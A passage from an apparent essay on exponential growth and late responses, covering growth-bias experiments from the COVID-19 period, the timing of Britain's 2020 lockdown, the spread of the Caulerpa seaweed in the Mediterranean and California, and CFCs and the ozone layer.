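Two other groups of students did better still when asked how long it would take to reach a million cases. The median answer in both was 30 days, which is correct. A month is a natural guess, but they also did well on a slower epidemic that doubled every eight days. The correct answer was then 80 days, and the median was 90 among students given the growth rate and 80 among those given the doubling time.

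Students did worst on the question governments faced that month, which was how much slowing the epidemic would help. Cutting daily growth from 26 to 9 percent would avoid about 985,000 of the million cases. The median estimate was 8,600 when growth was given as a daily rate and 82,000 when it was given as doubling times. These estimates were too low even compared with the students' own forecasts. Schonger and Sele later calculated that, among students who answered this question first, the estimated number of cases avoided was only about 37 percent of the difference between the student's own forecasts with and without the measures, and 14 percent with doubling times. But when students were asked how many days the measures would gain, their median answers were 60 and 50, and the correct answer was 50.

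Most of the students knew about the bias. Among those who forecast case numbers, 83 percent of the growth-rate group thought that most other participants had guessed too low, but 90 percent had guessed too low themselves. In the doubling-time group, the figures were 91 and 67 percent, respectively.

Correcting the error can change people's views of the countermeasures. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March. In the first, people guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose almost linearly, were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 46 percent. Conservatives' guesses rose more slowly than liberals' but were also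 higher for the early days, so conservatives were not simply playing down the number of cases.

In the second experiment, some people first read three sentences explaining that the virus spreads faster each day and that US cases kept doubling every three days. Their guesses were more accurate than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half had to write down four intermediate figures before the final one. Their final forecasts were 173 percent higher than the others', and they supported distancing and a lockdown more.

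Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third experiment with 124 German students in November 2020, after months of news about exponential growth. Helping participants with the steps again raised their forecasts, by 142 percent. It also clearly raised approval of limits on social contact. It did not clearly raise approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or part-time school attendance, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. They also re-examined the American data and suspected that 10 to 15 percent of those participants had not read the questions properly. Random answers to this task tend to be too high, which distorts the results. The effect on people's forecasts therefore appears reliable, while the effect on their support for anti-corona policies is probably smaller and varies by policy.

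*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) found that people who underestimated the growth of COVID-19 cases more also took fewer precautions and were more satisfied with their government's response, though this is only a correlation. Participants from 43 countries saw three weeks of real case counts from unnamed countries and earned a bonus for accurate forecasts of the next two weeks. In the later phase of the outbreaks, the median forecast for the fifth week was 18,000 cases, while the actual average was 55,934. Participants forecast better from raw numbers than from a graph, as Wagenaar's students had.

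Living through an epidemic did not seem to reduce the bias. Participants in countries that already had at least 1,000 cases were more biased than those in countries with fewer. These participants had seen a few weeks of growth, whereas the Israelis who judged price rises well had lived with inflation for years.

Most people followed the epidemic on charts. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented outbreaks and asked them to forecast the number of cases on day 30. Forecasts made with a logarithmic axis were about right when growth averaged 31 percent a day, but those made with a linear axis were too low. For the faster outbreaks, forecasts were worst when the linear axis ran to 10,000 cases, as it would on a chart that also showed a more advanced epidemic. In March 2020 many charts showed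 Britain next to Italy, which made the early British growth look almost flat.

It is less clear whether better charts change people's views on policy. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases* reports that the choice of axis made no difference to support for confinement, while *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* reports that it did affect policy preferences when the charts showed deaths. The whole field is small. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) found only about a dozen relevant studies in a search of five databases in early 2022. The experiments above tested students, volunteers and online workers rather than government ministers.

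### Britain's decisions from January to March

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the UK's governments in a crisis, first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, according to Hallett (2025), *Core decision-making and political governance*. This is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 report, which covers political decisions. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, calls February "a lost month", RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) reports. However, the Institute for Government's *Decision making in a crisis* (2020) found that school closures and social distancing were already under discussion that month.

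The UK government's strategy in early March was mitigation, which meant slowing the epidemic without trying to stop it. On 9 March, the day Italy locked down, Steven Riley of Imperial College London argued in a paper for the government's modelling group that the UK should replace mitigation with intense measures such as a lockdown. Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020) made the leaked paper public in June.

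The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* puts the turning point at 13 March. By then it was clear that cases were several times more numerous than advisers had estimated, and that hospitals could be overwhelmed under a mitigation strategy. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and whole households to quarantine if someone fell ill. *SAGE discussion on London lockdown* (2020) records that SAGE discussed tighter restrictions, up to a lockdown of London, on 18 March. The compulsory national lockdown came on 23 March.

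Advisers had been working with a doubling time that was too long. On 16 March Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the public that without drastic action cases could double every five or six days. Pellis and colleagues estimated from the British data that cases were doubling in just over three days, and *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (2020) puts the figure at 3.4 days. By 20 March the government's modelling group, SPI-M-O, had shortened its own estimate. Its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) reports that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to five days and that any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions.

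The table shows how much it matters whether the doubling time is five days or three. The last two rows apply the earlier condition that a response must start while the harm is below 2^(−L/T) times the catastrophic level.

| | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in one week | 2.6-fold | 5-fold |
| Growth in 30 days | 64-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Time from 1% of intensive care capacity to 100% | 33 days | 20 days |
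| Latest point to act, with a two-week lag | 14% of capacity | 4% of capacity |
| Latest point to act, with a three-week lag | 5% of capacity | 0.8% of capacity |

An adviser who assumed that patient numbers doubled every five days would have waited too long, even with correct arithmetic. If the numbers were really doubling every three days, the true deadline would have passed between five and a half and eight and a half days before the calculated one.

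The data were also old. Pellis and colleagues observed a nine-day lag, much of it because Britain was testing only people ill enough to need hospital care. Missing a constant share of cases does not distort the doubling time, as they point out, but it does make the epidemic look smaller than it is. If there were four times as many cases as advisers thought, the epidemic was two doublings, or six days, further along.

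In its paper of 20 March, SPI-M-O also warned that London would very likely run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even if the government added measures that day. The end of the month was 11 days away, and the measures needed 14 to 21 days to take effect, so the warning came three to ten days too late. Hospitals got through April by adding beds and postponing other treatment, though some came under severe pressure.

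If cases had kept doubling every three days, they would have multiplied tenfold between 13 and 23 March, and 25-fold from 9 March, the date of Riley's paper. The true increase was probably smaller. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* finds that the doubling time lengthened to 5.8 days after the advice of 16 March. With that slowdown, infections grew four- or fivefold between 13 and 23 March, and about tenfold from 9 March. The slowdown showed in the case counts only ten days after the advice, so ministers could not yet see it when they ordered the lockdown.

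### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. According to the modelling it cites, this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025) puts this at 48 percent of first-wave deaths.

The estimated 48 percent reduction in deaths is smaller than a three-day doubling time would suggest. If infections had multiplied fivefold between 16 and 23 March, as it implies, stopping them a week earlier would have made the whole wave about a fifth of the size and prevented 80 percent of the deaths. A 48 percent reduction corresponds to slightly less than one doubling in that week. The estimate therefore seems to allow for a considerable slowdown after 16 March rather than simply extrapolating early growth.

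Wood, a statistician, reworked Imperial College's modelling with a colleague and wrote in the Spectator that he doubted new infections were still surging when the lockdown began. If he is right, an earlier compulsory lockdown would have saved fewer lives. Introducing the milder measures that slowed the epidemic sooner would still have helped, and the Inquiry says that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

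*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's objection that the Inquiry treats speculative modelling as established fact. They have a point about precision, since the Inquiry's summary gives the 23,000 figure without a range. But any estimate of an earlier lockdown's effect, including an estimate of zero, has to come from a model.

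Another objection is that an earlier lockdown would only have postponed the deaths. Spiked's *Locking down sooner was not the answer* (2021) argues that a smaller first wave would have led to an even bigger second wave than the one that killed over 90,000 people in the UK. The Inquiry's figure covers only the period up to 1 July 2020, so it does not answer this objection. But the UK began vaccinating in December 2020, and anyone whose infection was delayed until after their vaccination would have faced a much lower risk. Whether people stayed safe until then depended on how the government handled the pandemic that autumn.

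### Bias and the other causes of delay

Exponential growth bias can't have misled the modellers much, because they calculated the growth instead of guessing it. Their mistake was using a doubling time of five days, which was too long. That error alone is enough to explain a delay of about a week, which is how late the Inquiry judged the lockdown to be. The match is partly luck, since the lag and the starting level were both uncertain.

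Evans (2021), in *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, argues that British advisers could not have known better in time, because the data needed for early action did not yet exist, and that advisory bodies should therefore rely more on expert judgement. Riley's paper supports relying more on judgement, since he recommended intense measures on 9 March without waiting for better British data. Pellis and colleagues add that planners paid too much attention to the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one patient infects in a population without immunity. A growth rate of 0.25 a day is compatible with reproduction numbers from two to four or more. Planners need the doubling time to judge how soon to act, and analysts can read it directly from case counts, hospital admissions or deaths.

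Some reasons for waiting were unrelated to the speed of growth, including doubt that people would comply. Officials discussed "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions if these began too early. Hallett cites this as an example of advice for which nobody was clearly accountable. Doubts about compliance remained on 22 March, when the sender of a message quoted in the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* complained that many Londoners found the official advice unclear or ignored it. The Inquiry later found that the "Stay at Home" campaign was effective at getting people to comply.

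Another reason for delay was the concern among scientists and politicians, described by the New Statesman, that suppressing the first wave would leave the population with little immunity and exposed to a worse second one. Someone who believes this can see exactly how fast cases are growing and still want to wait. The Institute for Government found that ministers were also reluctant to accept the social and economic damage of a lockdown, but eventually did so to protect the National Health Service.

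Nobody measured the ministers' own sense of how fast cases were growing. Hutzler and colleagues suggest that politicians can't be expected to follow scientific advice that contradicts their gut feeling, but they did not test any politicians. The "lack of urgency" that the Inquiry criticises could be expected from the bias, but also from people who had received misleading assurances from the health department and believed the country was well prepared, and the Inquiry found both. The bias could also have done harm in a more specific way. Swiss participants were even worse at judging a change in the growth rate than at judging growth, so a minister who heard that the doubling time might be three days instead of five could easily have thought the difference was minor.

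The dates are rough evidence that wrong figures and slow data delayed ministers more than a failure to understand exponential growth did. If ministers had been unable to grasp it, better figures should not have moved them much, but in March they reacted within days. The advice of 16 March came three days after it became clear that there were several times more cases than previously thought, and the lockdown came three days after SPI-M-O's warning about London. That warning gave a date by which beds would run out, the form in which the Swiss students judged growth best.

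The UK and Welsh governments were slow to act in the autumn, even though testing had improved and ministers had already watched one epidemic grow exponentially. According to the Inquiry, the UK government chose weak restrictions in England despite warnings, when a short lockdown in late September or early October might have avoided the longer one that began on 5 November. The Welsh Government was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but did not begin a two-week lockdown until 23 October. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly, and its cases rose more gradually. Ignorance of the growth rate does not explain the English and Welsh delays well. Reluctance to lock down again is a better explanation, though exponential growth bias may have made waiting look less harmful than it was.

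Czechia locked down on 16 March, a week before the UK, and avoided almost all deaths in the first wave, as Spiked acknowledges. When cases rose again in the autumn, the same government hesitated, and by October 2021 the country had the sixth-highest COVID-19 death rate in the world. The government probably hesitated because ministers and voters were less willing to shut the country a second time, since ministers almost certainly understood exponential growth at least as well in October 2020 as they had in March.

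## An invasive seaweed in the Mediterranean and in California

Governments had years to act when the tropical seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* began to spread along the Mediterranean coast in the 1980s, whereas British ministers had days in March 2020. The spread of this bright green alga, which aquariums used as decoration, is the closest real case to the riddle of the lily pond. In 1984 the alga covered about one square metre of seabed off Monaco. By the end of 1997 it was present over some 4,600 hectares (46 square kilometres) in five countries, according to *Standardization proposal for the mapping of Caulerpa taxifolia expansion in the Mediterranean* (de Vaugelas, Meinesz and colleagues, 1999).

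GIS Posidonie (2000), a research group in Marseille, describes the Mediterranean population as apparently a single clone that spreads by fragments. A piece caught on an anchor or net can survive ten days out of the water and start a new colony where it falls back in. The catastrophic level is a dense carpet over most of the seabed where the plant can grow, which means stable bottoms down to 30 or 50 metres along much of the Mediterranean coast. Nobody has expressed that level in hectares, so the calculations below use 9,000 hectares, roughly the area affected at the end of 2000. The true level is certainly higher, so the calculated percentages of it are too high.

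### From one square metre to 9,000 hectares

No single survey covers the whole invasion, so the table's figures for the Mediterranean as a whole come from several sources. It uses de Vaugelas and colleagues' figures for 1984 and 1997, those for 1990 to 1992 in Zientzia.eus' *Advance the Caulerpa Taxifolia*, a January 1995 figure from the Catalan weekly El Temps (1995), and GIS Posidonie's estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 hectares for the end of 2000. The last four rows come from Belsher (2000), in *Suivi de l'expansion de l'algue Caulerpa taxifolia*, and follow one stretch of coast around Monaco that the French marine institute Ifremer surveyed with towed video cameras.

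| Where | Interval | Area at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean | 1984 to end of 1990 | 1 m² to 3 ha | 5 months |
| Mediterranean | 1991 | 3 to 30 ha | 3.6 months |
| Mediterranean | 1992 | 30 to 427 ha | 3.1 months |
| Mediterranean | End of 1992 to January 1995 | 427 to 1,400 ha | 14 months |
| Mediterranean | January 1995 to end of 1997 | 1,400 to 4,600 ha | 21 months |
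| Mediterranean | End of 1997 to end of 2000 | 4,600 to 9,000 ha | 37 months |
| Cap d'Ail to Menton | March to October 1992 | 50 to 180 ha | 4 months |
| Cap d'Ail to Menton | October 1992 to March 1994 | 180 to 600 ha | 10 months |
| Cap d'Ail to Menton | March 1994 to October 1995 | 600 to 730 ha | 67 months |
| Cap d'Ail to Menton | October 1995 to autumn 1998 | 730 to 1,300 ha | 43 months |

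Marine biologists at the University of Nice estimated that the area covered by the seaweed grew about sixfold each year, doubling every 4.6 months. This rate fits the first eight years well, but growth slowed sharply after 1992. If it had continued at the earlier rate, the seaweed would have covered 7 million square kilometres by the end of 2000, almost three times the area of the Mediterranean.

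Part of the reason is that a patch spreads from its edge. The plant's runners advance by up to two metres a year, so a patch with a radius of one metre can cover nine times the area a year later, while a patch with a radius of 100 metres gains at most 4 percent. The total keeps doubling only if fragments keep starting new colonies. Between June 1998 and July 2000 people reported 24 new sites on the French coast, in addition to the 51 already known. GIS Posidonie had expected more, and suspects that campaigns asking boat owners not to spread the plant had worked. Around Monaco the seaweed was also running out of room. In 1996 Ifremer found it on 321.5 of the 329 hectares it surveyed.

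The fastest recorded growth, in 1991 and 1992, is partly an artefact of how the data were collected. From 1991 scientists distributed more than 200,000 leaflets and posters a year asking people to report the plant, so some of the "new" area was probably newly discovered. Mappers also changed what they measured. They could directly measure the area the plant covered at a small site, but at a larger one they drew a boundary around all the colonies. In an example from de Vaugelas and colleagues, five colonies cover 135 square metres inside a boundary enclosing 431. Switching from the first measure to the second adds 1.7 doublings without any growth. By a still rougher measure, two sites near Monaco and Menton totalled 1,300 hectares in 1993, but Ifremer's camera surveys did not record that much on nearly the same stretch of coast until 1998.

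### Nearly nine doublings before a ban

Divers from Monaco's Oceanographic Museum told Alexandre Meinesz, a marine biologist in Nice, about the seaweed in 1989. When he dived there that August, it formed an unbroken carpet between 5 and 35 metres down. According to NOVA's *Chronology of an Invasion*, it covered about one hectare, and he first warned the authorities in Monaco and France that same year. *Introduction et invasion de l'algue tropicale Caulerpa taxifolia en Méditerranée nord-occidentale* (Meinesz and Hesse, 1991), the first scientific paper on the seaweed, predicted that it would spread very rapidly. By then colonies had turned up 3 kilometres east of Monaco and 150 kilometres west of it.

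| Date | Event | Latest known area | Doublings since the 1989 warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Meinesz dives and warns the authorities | 1 ha | 0 |
| March 1991 | Meinesz and Hesse submit their paper | 3 ha | 1.6 |
| Early 1992 | Officials and scientists meet at Ifremer and agree to monitor the spread | 30 ha | 4.9 |
| March 1993 | France bans the sale, use and dumping of the plant | 427 ha | 8.7 |
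| 1998 | France adopts a five-year national plan | 4,600 ha | 12.2 |

The area covered by the seaweed had already doubled about 13 times before Meinesz saw it. The ban came three and a half years after his first dive and did nothing about the plants already in the sea. The 1998 plan allocated 5 million francs to research, monitoring, prevention and developing removal methods. By 1999, two European research programmes on the seaweed had cost about 16 million francs, half of which went to scientists' salaries.

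During those years people argued about where the plant came from. Meinesz and Hesse blamed the museum, which had grown it in its tanks for about 15 years and stood directly above the first patch. According to NOVA, the museum played down the threat. A rival theory was that the seaweed had migrated from the Red Sea. The argument probably affected the response, since few governments would pay to remove a plant that had arrived naturally. Swiss geneticists later found that the Mediterranean plants were identical to the aquarium strain and different from wild tropical ones.

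They also disagreed about the harm. GIS Posidonie reports that fish became less abundant in the longest-colonised areas and that edible sea urchins could vanish from dense beds. Some fishermen around Menton said their catches had fallen by up to half, but those in the less affected Var region noticed no effect. Meinesz and Hesse had feared that fish eating the seaweed might become poisonous to people, but researchers found no evidence of this.

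There is little sign that exponential growth bias caused the delay. Nobody tested how officials pictured the growth, but scientists had given them a growth rate and a forecast. Officials lacked a suitable law. France had no general rules on introducing foreign species into the wild until 1995, so ministers had to base the 1993 ban on a 1976 nature protection act.

### The collapse

In 2000 GIS Posidonie thought the seaweed was unlikely to disappear naturally. By then it was close to its peak in Liguria, the Italian region east of Monaco. *A tale of two invaders* (Montefalcone, Morri and colleagues, 2015) estimates that it occupied about 8,600 hectares there between 1994 and 2000 and no more than 150 between 2009 and 2013. The peak figure is rough because it is based partly on broad size classes. On the French coast, according to NEMESIS's *Species Regional Summary*, the population peaked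 in 2007 and was shrinking by 2009. It also declined in Croatia, Tunisia, southern Italy and the Balearic Islands. Nobody knows why, but one suggested cause is large swings in water temperature, because the decline was greatest in the coldest parts of the sea.

Montefalcone and colleagues conclude that the danger to native species was much lower than scientists had predicted. They contrast the forecast of sixfold yearly growth with the 1.63-fold growth they calculate for Liguria. Their figure is an average that runs into the late 1990s, so growth could still have been sixfold in the early years. But anyone who expected that rate to last made the opposite mistake to Wagenaar's students, by extending exponential growth far past the point where it ended. A related seaweed, *Caulerpa cylindracea*, had worried people less, but it spread over about 12,500 hectares in Liguria and was still expanding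 in 2013.

The collapse came only after two decades of invasion. GIS Posidonie had warned that algal communities on rock could recover if the seaweed retreated, but that lost seagrass meadows and sea fans would not recover on a human timescale.

### When divers could no longer keep up

By GIS Posidonie's estimate, a diver removing the seaweed by hand clears one square metre an hour. Suppose that France and Monaco had hired 100 divers, each of whom spent 800 hours a year clearing it. Together they would have removed R = 8 hectares a year. A seaweed that covers A hectares and doubles every T years gains A × ln 2/T hectares a year, so the divers make progress only if

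A < R × T / ln 2.

With a doubling time of 4.6 months, the limit is about 4.5 hectares. The seaweed passed that size in early 1991, around the time Meinesz and Hesse submitted their paper. That was 0.05 percent of the 9,000 hectares it later reached, and most of the coast was still untouched.

Hiring twice as many divers would have doubled the limit and delayed the seaweed reaching it by 4.6 months. Croatian teams covered colonies with opaque sheets at about 15 square metres an hour. At that speed, the same number of divers would have gained only 18 months, and the sheets work only in calm water. The real limit was probably below 4.5 hectares, because divers miss fragments that grow back, especially among rocks and seagrass. Clearing the patch off Monaco in 1989 would not have been enough either, because other divers had already seen the plant at Cap Martin in 1987.

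Small colonies could be controlled. Divers in the Port-Cros national park, east of Toulon, stopped the spread by removing patches of less than 10 square metres, and the Balearic government contained a 200-square-metre patch in Mallorca. At Saint-Cyprien, near the Spanish border, a patch grew from 5 square metres in 1991 to more than 900 by January 1995. GIS Posidonie's rule of thumb is that a new colony can no longer be controlled after about five years.

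### Seventeen days in California

On 12 June 2000 the same strain turned up in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, north of San Diego. Raloff reported in Science News that it covered about 1,500 square metres. According to NEMESIS, crews began treating it within 17 days, which is about an eighth of the early Mediterranean doubling time. They spread plastic sheets over the plants, weighed down the edges with sandbags and injected chlorine bleach underneath. They also treated a second infestation, at Huntington Harbour near Los Angeles.

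The last plant in the lagoon appeared in September 2002, according to Merkel & Associates' *Caulerpa taxifolia Eradication and Surveillance at Agua Hedionda Lagoon* (2006). Divers kept searching for years, and officials declared both infestations eradicated on 12 July 2006. SCWRP's *Agua Hedionda Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication Program* gives the cost for the lagoon as $6 million. That is $4,000 for each square metre of seaweed, though much of the work was searching after the seaweed was gone.

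California could act quickly partly because the seaweed had already invaded the Mediterranean. The United States had listed the plant as a noxious weed in 1999, so nobody had to prove from a small patch in a lagoon that it was dangerous. The federal *Eradication Program at Agua Hedionda Lagoon* cites the damage in Europe when introducing the all-out effort. California Water Boards' *Eradication of Destructive, Invasive, Non-native Seaweed Announced* describes how public agencies and private groups formed a joint action team shortly after the discovery, with eradication as its goal. The regional water board treated the invasion like an oil spill, which released emergency money. The team could also call on a marine biology firm that already worked along that coast.

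The Californians also had an easier job, because plastic sheets work much better in a sheltered lagoon than on an exposed rocky coast. But the patch that Meinesz saw in 1989 was only 2.7 doublings larger than the one in the lagoon, or about a year's growth. The Californians could see in Monaco what exponential growth would do to their coast, an example that people facing a harm for the first time don't have.

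### Eradication by size of infestation

Weeds on land show a similar limit. Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002) reviewed one agency's campaigns against 18 weed species. Eradication usually worked on infestations smaller than one hectare. It succeeded in only a quarter to a third of cases between one and 1,000 hectares, and they considered it unlikely to be feasible above 1,000 hectares. Most of these were agricultural weeds, and later researchers expect worse results in natural areas. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* notes that people often prescribe eradication but seldom achieve it.

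EPPO's *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) summarises an analysis of 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. The analysis tested whether success depended on reaction time, the extent of the infestation, knowledge of the species, or being on an island. Only the extent was clearly related to success. Delay still matters, because a fast-growing species spreads in the meantime. At the seaweed's early rate, an infestation would grow from one hectare to 1,000, or ten doublings, in less than four years.

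The warning-time formula therefore needs a correction for harms that people can control only while they are small. If control fails at a share g of the catastrophic level, people have

T × log₂(g/f)

between detection and the loss of control, instead of T × log₂(1/f). The response lag has to fit into this shorter time. For a harm that doubles every year, is first noticed at one percent and becomes uncontrollable at ten percent, the warning falls from 6.6 years to 3.3. If f is larger than g, there is no warning at all.

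When Meinesz dived, the seaweed covered about 0.01 percent of the 9,000 hectares it would later reach (f), and the hundred divers could have kept up with it until it covered 0.05 percent (g). That left about two of the 13 doublings in which to remove it. An observer who first noticed the seaweed at one percent, or 90 hectares, would have seen it around May 1992, more than four doublings after the divers could have kept up.

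## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Divers can pull up a patch of seaweed if they find it early enough, but nobody can collect a gas that has mixed into the whole atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies put into spray cans, refrigerators and foam, destroy the ozone that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet (UV) light. The only remedy was to stop making them. Governments did that through a treaty that every country has joined, and the damage stopped growing long before it became catastrophic. The catastrophic level here is the loss of two-thirds of the world's ozone, which Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*

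### Thirteen years from prediction to treaty

According to AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, a chemical industry tally, companies made about 149,000 tonnes of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, in 1960 and 813,000 tonnes in 1974. That is growth of 13 percent a year, or a doubling every 5.7 years.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted in the journal Nature that the gases would destroy ozone. Production fell by 14 percent the next year, before any country had a national ban, though a recession probably contributed. It recovered by 8 percent in 1976, fell every year from then until 1982 and then rose again. The table sets AFEAS's production figures beside the main events. The end of production in developed countries comes from NOAA's *Climate Monitoring and Diagnostics Laboratory Summary Report No. 24*,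 and the peak around 2000 from WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. (NOAA is the American weather and ocean agency, and WMO is the World Meteorological Organization.)

| Date | Event | Years since the prediction | CFC-11 and CFC-12 made that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their prediction | 0 | 813,000 t |
| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC spray cans; Canada, Norway and Sweden take similar steps around this time | 4 | 681,000 t |
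| March 1985 | Governments agree the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits on CFCs | 10.8 | 703,000 t |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | 10.9 | 703,000 t |
| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC use by the late 1990s | 13.2 | 807,000 t |
| January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force | 14.5 | 682,000 t |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end production by 2000 | 16 | 464,000 t |
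| November 1992 | Governments agree in Copenhagen to bring the end forward to 1996 | 18.4 | 403,000 t |
| January 1996 | Developed countries end almost all production | 21.5 | 71,000 t |
| About 2000 | Ozone-depleting gases peak in the Antarctic stratosphere | 26 | 34,000 t |

The treaty came 13.2 years after the prediction (2.3 doublings at the growth rate of the 1960s and early 1970s) and 2.3 years after scientists reported the ozone hole (0.4 doublings). But the response lag runs until the harm stops growing, which happened around 2000, so the lag was 26 years (4.5 doublings) from the prediction and 15 years (2.6 doublings) from the report of the hole. By the earlier formula, with a lag of 4.5 doublings, people have to detect the harm below about 4 percent of its catastrophic level.

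Annual production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 was no higher in 1987 than in 1974, and this pause in growth gave diplomats much of the time they needed. Cumulative production rose from 7.5 million to 16.4 million tonnes over the same period, or 1.1 doublings. If annual production had continued to grow by 13 percent a year, the total would have reached about 35 million tonnes.

There is little sign that exponential growth bias delayed the treaty. Molina and Rowland's forecast assumed constant emissions, so nobody had to imagine growth to see the danger. Companies and scientists argued over whether the chemistry was right.

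### Theory before measurement

CFCs are so inert that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift up for years until they reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule.

Molina and Rowland could calculate the damage from reaction rates and production figures, without measuring any loss of ozone. In 1975 they estimated that CFCs had destroyed about 1 percent of the ozone layer and would eventually destroy up to 15 or 20 percent if emissions stayed constant. A 1 percent loss is 1.5 percent of the catastrophic level, and it was too small to distinguish from natural variation. A good theory lets scientists identify a harm while it is still too small to measure. In principle, chemists who knew the reaction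 rates could have made the same prediction after the first few tonnes of CFCs.

Measurements of CFCs in the air gave no warning of harm without a theory to interpret them. The British scientist James Lovelock detected the gases before anyone suspected they were harmful. According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, he concluded in a 1973 paper that they posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later, Molina and Rowland started from measurements like his and reached the opposite conclusion.

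But the theory covered only reactions between gases. Over Antarctica, chlorine also destroys ozone through reactions involving cloud particles, in very cold air that a ring of winds traps each winter. So the first severe damage appeared in a place and on a scale that nobody had predicted. A blog post published by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2009) recounts that instruments had already detected the hole, but scientists dismissed the readings as bad data.

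### Why the harm outlasted the emissions

Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. Each year's emissions therefore add to nearly everything that factories and spray cans released before. If the atmosphere holds a stock S of a gas, people release E of it each year and the average lifetime is τ years, the stock changes each year by

E − S/τ.

Suppose the stock is 1,000 units, releases are 100 units a year and the lifetime is 100 years. Only 10 units break down in the first year, so the stock grows by 90. If releases halve, it still grows by 40. To stop it growing, people have to cut releases by 90 percent.

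| Yearly releases from now on | Stock after 10 years | Stock after 50 years | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change) | 1,856 | 4,541 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 1,381 | 2,574 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 905 | 607 | 0 |

With no change in releases, the stock in this example grows tenfold. Molina and Rowland predicted a 10- to 30-fold increase for CFCs on the same assumption. The original Montreal Protocol would only have halved CFC use, so the gases would have kept accumulating. The later agreements in London and Copenhagen stopped the growth.

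The atmosphere behaved as the example suggests. CFC-11 and CFC-12 production was slightly lower in 1984 than in 1977. Yet *Global and hemispheric means of CFC-11 and CFC-12 from the NOAA/CMDL flask sampling program* reports that over those years the concentration of CFC-11 rose by a steady 9 parts per trillion a year, and that of CFC-12 by 17. Someone who looked only at the production figures could have thought the problem was under control. (The Irish savers who failed to add up their own pension payments made a similar mistake.)

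Some CFCs reached the air long after companies made them. An industry estimate in the UN Environment Programme's files assumed that rigid foam lost 10 percent of its CFC-11 during manufacture and the rest over the next 20 years. On that assumption, a foam panel made in 1987 would have leaked until 2007. NOAA (2026) dates the largest ozone hole on record to 9 September 2000, thirteen years after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

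### The world without a treaty

Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting gases and production of them grew by 3 percent a year, doubling every 23 years. In the simulation, the world loses 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. By 2060, the UV radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

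The global loss in this simulation grows about fourfold in 45 years, at roughly the same rate as production. But in the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stays constant until about 2053 and then collapses to near zero by 2058. Production grows by only 16 percent in those five years. The collapse occurs because the air there has become cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Ozone measurements from that region would have shown nothing wrong until the collapse began.

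*Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate* describes later modelling by Young and colleagues in which biologically harmful UV-B rises by about 400 percent over the century. In the model, damaged plants store less carbon, which adds 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming, though with large uncertainties. According to *Interactive effects of changes in UV radiation and climate on terrestrial ecosystems*, the radiation would probably have exceeded what most species can tolerate.

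The simulations that run to the middle or end of the century assume that governments would have done nothing about the damage, which is hard to believe. Estimates for the recent past depend less on that assumption. According to *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health*, without the treaty the UV index would have risen by up to 20 percent between 1996 and 2020 in the latitudes where most people live.

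### A slow recovery

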